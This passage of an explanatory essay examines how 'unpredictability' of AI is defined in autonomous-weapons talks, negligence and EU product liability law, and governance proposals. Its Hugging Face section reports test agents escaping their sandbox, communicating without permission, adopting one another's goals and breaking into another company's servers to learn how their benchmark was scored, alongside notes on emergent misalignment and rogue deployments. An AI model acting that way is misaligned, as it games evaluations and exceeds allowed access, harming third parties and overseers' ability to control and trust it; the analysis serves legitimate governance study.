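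These restrictions can make the effects predictable without any change to the weapon. If the army lets the drone search only 4 square kilometres for ten minutes, soldiers can check the whole area for civilians shortly before the launch. Like the Machinery Regulation, the draft also includes a rule about one cause of unpredictability. Under this rule, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters, including through real-time learning, without human intervention.

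Reaching Critical Will, an organisation that monitors disarmament talks, reported in January 2026 that participants, including some governments, had asked to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems altogether.

The text again referred to predictability when the experts met for the last time, from August 31 to September 4. In an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains two changes to the paragraph. One requires the weapon's effects, as well as its operation, to be predictable. The other removes the word "adequate" because delegations had found it ambiguous.

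Russia replied that it still did not know what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them. Pakistan defined a system as predictable if people can anticipate its behaviour, and reliable if it consistently behaves as anticipated. It argued that without both properties commanders cannot judge whether an attack will be lawful, and that investigators need traceability and explainability to establish afterwards who was responsible.

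Pakistan's definition still doesn't specify how accurate a forecast has to be. According to another United Nations transcript, Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the text required, and it supported a proposal by France and Australia to restore "adequately or sufficiently". Those words would help somewhat, since no weapon is perfectly predictable and an unqualified requirement might rule out all of them. But states could still disagree about whether a 97% success rate is sufficient.

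The United States objected to paragraph 32, the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. It could accept the two concepts but did not want a new prohibition on what existing ones already covered. The objection is partly right. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, already forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. It also forbids attacks that the attacker may expect to cause excessive harm to civilians. That second rule assumes that attackers can form some expectation of the harm, and paragraph 32 would state explicitly that they must not use the weapon if they cannot.

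In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) named paragraph 32 among the prohibitions that states should keep. It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature. These two proposals depend less on forecasting, because an inspector can often determine what kind of target a weapon is built to attack.

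### What governments agreed in 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. Shortly beforehand, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey still listed paragraph 32 among the paragraphs on what states "must" do. Turkey stated for the record that it understood these paragraphs to restate existing obligations, not create new ones.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. It can be a combination of weapons and other components that operate together. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that people cannot always determine in advance which components make up the weapon, because in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, one sensor may find the target today and another tomorrow. This also makes it harder to show that a weapon is technically predictable, since engineers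 cannot test a combination that does not exist yet.

When the chair presented the report a week later, he said that its safety measures are based on a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. His summary, in the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not mention predictability. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also says that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but calls it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

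Those negotiations have not begun. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed launching them at the review conference in November, where any single country could block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on November 21 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules.

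As of December 2026, the Convention therefore contains no specific ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war still apply to them. A commander who sends the drone over the city with no idea how many civilians it might kill could break those laws, even if the drone performed well in the desert.

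## Foreseeability in liability law

A court in a liability case looks back at a harm that has already happened, whereas lawmakers and army commanders have to judge an AI system before it hurts anyone. The court may still have to decide what people could have foreseen. In the United States, people injured by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. They will generally lose if a reasonable developer would not have anticipated that kind of harm.

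Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, examines this rule using an imaginary hospital where an AI agent schedules treatments and assigns operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody could have predicted the error because it came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. The family could reply that anyone who builds such an agent should expect it to make mistakes that injure patients, and both claims may be true.

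### Duty, breach and proximate cause

To win, the family must show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach in fact caused an injury. The breach must also be the "proximate cause", meaning it is connected closely enough to the injury for liability to be fair. Foreseeability can affect whether duty, breach and proximate cause are established.

In a negligence case, a judge decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package out of his arms. It contained fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court found that the railway owed her no duty, because the guards could not have foreseen any danger to her. A dissenting judge thought people owe a duty of care to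 everyone, and that foreseeability should be considered as part of proximate cause.

American courts still disagree about whether foreseeability should help decide if a defendant owed a duty. Abungu reports that Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from that question. Most states have kept it, and some, such as New York, look closely at the facts of each case. In such a state, a judge who found this particular scheduling error unforeseeable could end the family's case before a jury heard it.

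If the defendant had a duty, the jury usually decides whether the defendant breached it. Jurors consider how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was, and what precautions were available. The exact injury does not have to be foreseeable. Suppose two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they created the same risks.

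Under the formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose tests show that the hospital's agent wrongly delays one urgent patient in 10,000, each such delay does $1 million of harm on average, and the hospital has 5,000 urgent patients a year. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. If having a nurse approve every move down the list would cost $50,000 a year, a developer who left out that step was probably careless. The calculation requires an error rate, but nobody has to foresee which patient the agent will delay or why.

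To decide proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk the defendant's carelessness created. The claim can fail at this step if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was unforeseeable.

### How to describe the harm

The answer at each stage depends on how precisely someone describes what happened. The table describes the same death in four ways, using an invented cause for the error.

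| Description | Could a reasonable developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| After the hospital renamed a field in its database, the agent read "urgent" as "routine" and moved this patient from first place to ninth | Almost certainly not |
| The agent gave an urgent patient too low a priority | Yes, since setting priorities is its job |
| A scheduling error injured a patient | Yes |
| A malfunctioning AI agent injured somebody | Yes, and so could almost anyone |

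Long before AI, courts had to decide whether someone is liable for an accident when its general kind was foreseeable but its details were not. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) discusses *United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949), an American case in which an employee was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, causing an explosion that killed the employee. The court held the employer liable because anyone could have foreseen that gasoline near an open flame might explode, even though nobody could have foreseen the rat's part in it.

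Two British cases show how much can depend on how a court describes the harm. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A lamp fell in, the vapour exploded, and a boy was severely burned. The House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a bath of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover underwent a chemical change, and shortly afterwards the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, so the man lost. If the judges had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid", he would probably have won.

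Abungu expects the same dispute over AI agents, with plaintiffs describing the risk in general terms and defendants pointing to the particular chain of events. A very general description makes every harm foreseeable, so the test excludes nothing, while a very detailed one makes almost every harm unforeseeable. A sensible middle course is a description that would have helped someone decide on a precaution. "An urgent patient loses their place" is specific enough to suggest an approval step, which would work whether the error came from a renamed field or something else.

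### The argument that AI breaks the test

Some legal scholars think that a better description of the harm will not solve the problem. The judge Curtis Karnow doubts that American negligence or strict liability can deal with truly autonomous robots. (Under strict liability, defendants pay even if they took reasonable care.) *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) summarises his argument that these doctrines rely on foreseeability, but a complicated robot interacts with a complicated environment in ways that make its actions and the resulting harms unforeseeable in the legal sense.

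In 2015, the law professor Ryan Calo drew attention to emergent behaviour, which comes from the interaction of a system's parts and can surprise everyone involved. Yavar Bathaee asked in 2018 how a court could expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system will do if its builders cannot.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi accept that some AI systems fail the legal test of foreseeability. They propose guarantee schemes, modelled on those that protect customers when a financial firm fails, to pay victims whose lawsuits had little chance of success because the harm was unforeseeable or the case too complex or expensive. The AI industry would provide at least part of the money. They do not want courts to make developers strictly liable instead, which they think would punish innovation and merely avoid the question of fault.

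Such a fund could help the patient's family without years of litigation. But if every developer contributed the same amount, none would save money by being careful. Contributions that rise with a company's accident record, as car insurance premiums do, would reduce this problem.

The legal scholars Maarten Herbosch and Gabriel Weil, whose work Abungu builds on, think the existing test works for AI. Herbosch argues that a developer can be liable if the category of harm was foreseeable, even when the AI made its mistake in a surprising way. Weil similarly proposes that proximate cause be satisfied if a reasonable developer would have anticipated the general risk. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) likewise finds that AI has not yet displaced traditional doctrines such as foreseeability. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) warns that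 calling AI "unpredictable" can mislead people assessing liability law, because AI causes harm through particular applications, and people can keep control of those applications.

These replies are convincing for most accidents, since new technology mostly injures people in familiar ways. A self-driving car may hit a pedestrian because of an error no human driver would make, but being hit by a car is a well-known danger.

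Showing that a general kind of harm was foreseeable may help establish proximate cause without establishing breach. Suppose a company fine-tuned a chatbot on insecure code in 2023, before anyone had heard of emergent misalignment, and the chatbot then gave a user dangerous medical advice. Bad advice from chatbots was already a familiar kind of harm, so the company might well lose on proximate cause. But the user would also have to show that a reasonable company would have acted differently. In 2023, few engineers would have seen training a model on code as a reason to check its medical advice.

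Knowing that a system follows fixed rules does not show whether a harm was foreseeable either. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) discusses lawyers who filed court documents containing material that an AI had made up. It argues that such fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk because it can be calculated from a model's design and the user's prompt. The conclusion is right, but the calculation adds little support because outsiders may be unable to do it, as with Turing's Manchester program. Lawyers should expect invented cases because courts have already punished other lawyers for filing them.

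### Is unpredictability a choice?

Abungu thinks that Herbosch and Weil have not fully explained why courts should respond to unpredictable AI by widening the range of foreseeable harms. Abungu draws a reason from a 2024 article by Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar about abstraction, the way engineers decide what to include in a problem. For example, an engineer may define a coffee machine as something that turns water and beans into coffee. This definition leaves out where the water and beans come from, which implies that supplying them is somebody else's responsibility.

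Abungu argues that AI developers make similar choices. They use large neural networks because these are more accurate than simpler models that people can understand. They also specify a reward and let the system learn how to earn it, instead of writing a rule for every case. The systems' opacity and unpredictability result from these choices, so developers should not be able to use either as an excuse.

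The proposal is narrower than the argument and covers only personal injuries from agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. In states where judges examine the facts closely before recognising a duty, they would instead treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of a developer's agent as foreseeable. The rules on breach and proximate cause would not change. The heart patient's family would get its case to a jury, but the developer could still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

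Abungu answers three objections to the premise. The first is that unpredictability comes from the nature of these systems and the limits of what designers can know. Abungu replies that more thoughtful design could reduce it considerably. The second is that companies spend heavily on making models easier to interpret. Abungu regards this as an attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first. The third is that the whole industry builds AI this way. This objection carries little weight because courts can find an entire industry careless.

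The first objection deserves a fuller answer, since some kinds of unpredictability are much easier to avoid than others.

| Source of unpredictability | Can the developer avoid it? | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Yes | Variety in the answers |
| Rounding differences between runs | Yes | Speed |
| Learning after sale | Yes | Adaptation to each customer |
| A network too complex for people to follow | For some tasks | Accuracy, or the ability to do the task at all |
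| Situations missing from the training data | In part | Money for more data, or some of the system's uses |
| What users, attackers and other systems do | No, but the developer can limit the damage | Some of the system's functions |
| Effects that nobody has discovered yet | Only by not releasing the system | The product |

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane calls hardware-caused variation between runs inescapable, but developers can remove rounding differences if they accept slower software.

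*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) points out that even a system that does not learn after sale can give unpredictable results if its training data represent some situations poorly, or if it has fitted those data too closely. More data help, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of relevant features, so no developer can cover every combination.

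Simpler designs can also behave unexpectedly. The Mars Polar Lander's software, which was not a neural network, shut off the engines too early. And for some tasks, a developer has no simpler design to choose. A short list of rules can rank patients by urgency, but it cannot reliably read a doctor's letter.

Abungu's premise therefore works best where a safer design would have done the same job. The developer of the hospital's system could have added an ordinary rule that no urgent patient moves down the list without a doctor's consent. It chose not to, and the unpredictability of the rest of the system is a poor excuse for leaving the rule out. The premise is much weaker for effects that nobody had discovered. The developer chose to release its product, much as a drug company chooses to sell a medicine that may have unknown side effects. That choice may be a good reason to make the company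 pay, but it does not make the side effects foreseeable. Strict liability would justify payment for the same reason without broadening the meaning of "foreseeable".

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, add that negligence liability for unforeseeable harms is unlikely to make anyone more careful, since people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that such liability may still encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models, and that it gives injured people access to a remedy. The reply is reasonable because approval steps, limited permissions and gradual release protect people from errors nobody has imagined.

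### Looking at the failure and at the tests

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that many of the difficulties in applying liability law to AI come from a "foreseeability gap", in which AI systems make unusual errors but traditional legal categories assume foreseeable ones. It proposes basing liability on the reason for an AI system's failure. Under this proposal, developers would have to prioritize provenance, the ability to trace where the parts of their work came from.

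At the hospital, such records might show that the developer's training data contained hardly any urgent heart patients, which would suggest the developer was responsible, or that the hospital had renamed a field against the developer's instructions, which would suggest the hospital was. Assigning responsibility this way seems fairer than asking whether anyone could have imagined the error.

Investigators may not be able to find out why an AI system failed. Fernández Llorca and colleagues studied hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. They found that even if the defendant handed over its documents, training data and logs, an expert could still have serious difficulty proving a fault or defect. Researchers have also argued for over a year about why fine-tuning on insecure code makes a model behave maliciously, even though they can repeat the experiment.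 A court would need a rule for failures whose cause remains unknown, and the obvious candidate is to hold the party that kept poor records liable.

Rane would look at what the developer did before the accident. The "foreseeability paradox" in the title is that ordinary people cannot foresee harmful AI behaviour, while the developers who could foresee more of it with enough time and money have little incentive to try. A test that reveals a danger may give a future plaintiff proof that the developer knew about it.

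Withholding information can help a company even after an accident. In a case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company argued that the driver should have paid attention and intervened, but in 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible. Rane notes that the defence had long said it did not have the data that would show the cause, until the plaintiffs hired a forensic expert to recover them.

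Rane proposes changing what courts assume when they have no evidence. They would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. A developer could rebut these presumptions by publishing a thorough analysis of its system's behaviour, having independent testers try it on a representative range of real uses, letting outsiders verify the data and code, and reviewing the system again before anyone used it for a new purpose. Courts would also ask whether the developer had suppressed bad results and whether a person could override the system.

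Under this proposal, a self-driving car company could not defend itself merely by saying it did not know its car failed to recognise jaywalkers. It would have to show how it had tested the car with pedestrians. The proposal gives developers a reason to look for dangers, but it does not specify how much testing is enough. Rane imagines a car that recognises most jaywalkers but not red-haired ones. Even a good set of tests might miss that failure, and courts would still have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen it.

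*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) calls liability inadequate for governing the most advanced AI, and in some respects "actively perverse", partly because society relies on the developers themselves to discover the risks. It recommends that government bodies or neutral experts investigate the systems before any harm occurs.

### The European route

The European Union has concentrated on product liability, under which injured people must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, applies this rule to software, including AI.

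Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The heart patient's family could argue that people are entitled to expect a hospital scheduling system to keep urgent patients at the top of the list. They would not have to show that the developer could have foreseen the error.

The Directive also covers systems that change after sale. Under the European Commission's 2022 draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, courts would have had to consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn after deployment". The final version adds the ability to acquire new features. According to its preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This closely resembles Abungu's argument,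 although a preamble only guides courts in interpreting the binding articles.

Unforeseeability can still help a manufacturer through the "development risk defence". The manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This is much harder than arguing about foreseeability in a negligence case, because the manufacturer has to prove the defence and the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what a reasonable company would have known. A company that released a chatbot with emergent misalignment in 2023 might succeed, but it would have far more difficulty with one released today because the research is now public. Countries can also restrict the defence. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that a Commission-appointed expert group had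 suggested excluding it for systems that keep learning.

The Directive partly addresses the information gap that worries Rane. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

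Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put these rules into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The rules cover products put on the market after that date (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024), so the old law still governs earlier products. Some countries will probably be late. On December 4, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

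In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

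The withdrawal matters most to people whose losses the new Directive does not cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money. The customer would have to rely on a contract or on national fault-based law, and foreseeability can matter under both. For example, Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that the United Nations convention on international sales limits damages for breach of contract to losses that the breaching party foresaw or ought to have foreseen.

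## How the definition changes the causes and responses that count

People who define unpredictability differently often recommend different remedies, because each definition includes some causes of surprise and leaves out others, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

Seven causes could surprise the clinic. The table shows which of them count under each of five definitions: the broad one, and those based on hazard analysis, the best available predictor, limits in principle, and legal foreseeability.

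| Cause | Broad | Missing from the hazard analysis | Best predictor's error | In principle | Unforeseeable in law | Most suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes | Rarely, since tests reveal the rate | Single results yes, rates no | Only for predictors without the seed | Rarely | Testing over repeated runs, and checks on important outputs |
| Distribution shift | Yes | If nobody listed the new conditions | If the predictor has no data on them | For some observers who see only past behaviour | Sometimes | Restricted use |
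| Badly specified goal | Yes | If nobody listed the shortcut | Not once tests reveal a consistent fault | For observers who know nothing about the goal | Rarely | Testing for shortcuts, and liability for developers who skip it |
| New ability | Yes | If nobody imagined it | Often | No proof | Sometimes | Limits on development, and gradual release |
| Misuse | Yes | Rarely | Single attacks yes, common patterns no | No proof | Rarely | Monitoring, and restricted access |
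| Interaction between agents or other systems | Yes | If nobody listed the combination | Often | Only for guarantees about every possible program | Depends on how the court describes the harm | Monitoring, and insurance for the losses that remain |
| Users' mistaken beliefs | Yes | If nobody listed the misunderstanding | No | No | Rarely | User information |

A doctor who wrongly assumes that the clinic's program checks doses will be surprised when it misses an overdose, so the broad definition includes this case. A researcher who measured only the best available predictor's error would overlook the danger, because that predictor already accounts for the fact that the program does not check doses. The vendor could greatly reduce the danger with one sentence on the screen telling doctors this. Someone who used the broad definition would notice the danger, but might try to fix it by retraining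 the model.

Mistaking one cause for another can waste a lot of effort. Suppose the clinic blames sampling for missing findings that the program has learned to leave out. The clinic may have the program write each note several times and keep whatever most versions contain, but the findings will be missing from nearly all of them. Only the vendor can solve the problem, by changing what it rewards in training.

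Ordinary testing is a weak defence against new abilities, because people rarely write tests for abilities they have not imagined. Gradual release limits how many people a new ability affects. A pause in training gives researchers time to find out what a model can do, but it delays the model's benefits. A pause is therefore easier to justify when the model might gain a dangerous ability, such as hacking, than when it might gain a harmless one, such as speaking Polish.

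Liability and insurance determine who pays after something goes wrong, and they encourage prevention only if careful companies pay less. They are particularly useful when systems interact, because each company may have tested its own product properly and still contributed to the harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Tens of thousands of agents ran in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some of them got around the isolation, began to communicate, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests. As KQED points out, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

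Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for another way to pass. They had already worked out the answers, but believed that a checker would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. OpenAI had not installed such a checker, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the answers they had.

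An observer who knew that the agents wanted a high score and how OpenAI awarded it would therefore have expected them to submit their answers and stop. To predict what they actually did, the observer would also have needed to know what the agents mistakenly believed about the checker. Bellot and colleagues' theorems assume an AI that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have watched it, and these agents did not predict those effects correctly.

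Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their figures are approximate. They did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. The main source on that is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which lists four patterns that contributed to it: cheating to obtain a reward, persistence with tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198.

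At least four causes from the table contributed. The goal was badly specified, since training had sometimes rewarded complicated forms of cheating. The agents interacted in ways that OpenAI had not intended. A distribution shift probably contributed too, because OpenAI believes the agents had learned to collaborate in training exercises that allowed it and then collaborated where it was forbidden. The agents had also become good enough at hacking to find weaknesses that nobody had known about.

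Nobody misused the models, and sampling probably explains little of the overall result. Of the 533 agents active on the main message board when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A few refused, and one reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical". Someone who had seen the first hundred agents join could have predicted fairly confidently that most of the others would too, but not which ones would refuse.

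### Which definitions call the break-in unpredictable

Under the broad definition, the break-in was unpredictable to Hugging Face, whose chief executive called it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had done this autonomously. It also surprised OpenAI's leaders. But one OpenAI team had noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board or see how significant the communication was. For the company as a whole, the attack was at least partly what Bazerman and Watkins call a predictable surprise.

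Safety engineers would separate the escape from what followed. OpenAI isolated the agents because it knew they might do damage outside the test, so escape was a known hazard. It is less likely that anyone had listed as a hazard that hundreds of agents with different tasks would share their discoveries and divide up the work. Leveson's method might have revealed part of the danger, since analysts using it consider when continuing an action for too long would be harmful. An analyst could have answered "when the task is impossible" without imagining that Hugging Face would be involved.

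A good forecaster could have expected an event of this kind. METR had assessed the agents that four AI companies, including OpenAI, were using internally in February and March. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make such deployments hard to stop, but expected this to change substantially in the coming months. It did not forecast an attack on Hugging Face or give a probability that anyone could score for accuracy.

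Much of the uncertainty was epistemic, because OpenAI could also have reduced it by testing. After the attack, it built an evaluation that measures how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it during this benchmark. The rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. A forecaster with that result in June would have known that the test conditions made an attack far more likely.

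None of the arguments about unpredictability in principle shows that people could not have anticipated the break-in. The agents were not superintelligent, and investigators could read their reasoning. Rice's theorem implies that no checker could have allowed every harmless program the agents might write and blocked every harmful one, but OpenAI could have noticed that the agents were on the internet without such a checker.

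On November 16, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the next paragraph, Bonta writes that the models "do not behave predictably".

These two statements are compatible because the first is about the kind of harm and the second is about what the agents do while pursuing a task. The second also supports the first, since a company that knows its agents may act destructively should expect trouble if it does not contain them properly. OpenAI's remark that the agents' collaboration had "unpredictable consequences" may likewise be true of the details even if the harm was foreseeable.

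Bonta also writes that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents would be strong evidence that this one was foreseeable if many of them happened before July and resembled it, but the number alone does not show that they did.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This reply may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it would not help the company argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic had reported similar escapes, and METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies.

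Bonta is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, not negligence, so the court may never decide whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen the attack.

### Preparing for rare disasters

Proposals for governing AI also depend on what their supporters mean by unpredictability. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) follows Nassim Taleb in defining a black swan as an unexpected event that has an extreme impact and seems easy to explain afterwards. This is roughly the broad definition restricted to disasters, and it also leaves unclear whose expectations count. Kolt gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, but notes in a footnote that Taleb opposes calling it a black swan. Epidemiologists had warned of such a pandemic for years.

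Kolt proposes five principles. Regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harms, use several strategies that are unlikely to fail together, choose rules that will still work when there are many more AI systems, keep trying out new rules, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits. Regulators can prepare for a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular event, as METR's report shows, so they can apply the first principle even to black swans, which are unpredictable by definition.

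The break-in supports the second principle. OpenAI relied heavily on isolating the agents and was not monitoring their reasoning during these tests when the isolation failed. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

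Kolt also noted that in 2024 there was no publicly known agreement between companies on safety during research and development, and no database of incidents at that stage. This gap turned out to matter, because rules about releasing products would have done little to prevent the break-in. Most of the agents were copies of a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

The fourth principle leads to a way of estimating how many dangers remain undiscovered. Kolt imagines a scheme that pays people for finding faults in high-risk AI systems. Regulators test the scheme by secretly planting faults and seeing whether anyone reports them. If people found 30 of 50 planted faults, regulators could estimate that the scheme misses about 40% of the real ones. The estimate works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, and regulators would find it hard to plant faults that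 nobody can imagine.

### Acting early on weak evidence

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, treat unpredictability as a property of the system more than of the observer. They describe AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and small changes can have large effects, and say that such systems are inherently unpredictable. One of their examples is OpenAI's o3 model, which solved over 25% of the problems in a difficult mathematics benchmark when earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to be too hard for AI for at least several years. The example shows that the result surprised an excellent expert, which is weaker evidence than a claim of inherent unpredictability needs.

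Their practical advice does not require anything so strong. They want regulators to be able to act early and on a large scale, adapt rules as conditions change, and accept weaker evidence when a danger could spread quickly. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim tests reveal a dangerous ability. They argue that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of a precaution only adds up.

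Suppose an early test suggests that a fault may be spreading through connected systems. A precaution costing $1 million would prevent all the damage, but the full test results will take ten weeks and arrive too late to act on. If the damage starts at $100,000 and doubles every week, it will reach about $102 million by then, so the precaution is worth its cost if the chance that the fault is real is more than about 1%. If the damage instead grows by $100,000 a week, it will reach only $1.1 million, and the chance has to be above 90%.

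The case for acting on weak evidence therefore depends on how fast the harm grows, which regulators may not know in advance. During the break-in, the share of agents on the message board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent made a breakthrough. A monitor that waited for conclusive evidence would have reacted too late. But a regulator who treats every early sign as the start of a cascade will impose many unnecessary precautions. Kolt and colleagues leave the exact thresholds to future work.

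They also criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk by "reasonably foreseeable" effects. This is somewhat unfair, because a risk can also count as systemic because of the model's reach. The criticism applies better to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which don't require a company to prepare for an unforeseeable harm until somebody discovers it.

### Insurance, reasonable precautions and impossibility

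Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation, argues for insurance over risk management. Her argument makes most sense if unpredictability means what Knight called uncertainty, where nobody can measure the probabilities. A risk manager who does not know what might go wrong, or how often, cannot calculate which precautions are worthwhile. But an insurance policy can cover a certain type of loss whatever caused it. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, it could pay for repairs without anyone having to prove that the attack was foreseeable.

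But insurers also need probabilities. If the annual chance of a $100 million loss could be anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the expected annual loss is between $10,000 and $1 million. An insurer may charge close to $1 million, cap the payout, or refuse to cover AI agents at all. Insurance therefore works best for losses that are hard to predict individually but common enough for insurers to estimate how often they happen, such as the clinic's missing allergies. For rarer disasters, somebody still has to guess the probability, and money may not repair the harm.

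In their CETaS paper, Taddeo and colleagues propose keeping the risk from unpredictable AI as low as reasonably practicable. This standard, from British safety law, requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Suppose each of the clinic's five missing allergies a year has a 1% chance of causing $500,000 of harm, which makes the expected harm $25,000 a year. Having a nurse check every allergy line would cost $40,000. The clinic could defend skipping the check under the *Carroll Towing* formula, because it costs more than the expected harm. It would probably have to pay for the check under the CETaS standard, since $40,000 is not grossly more than $25,000.

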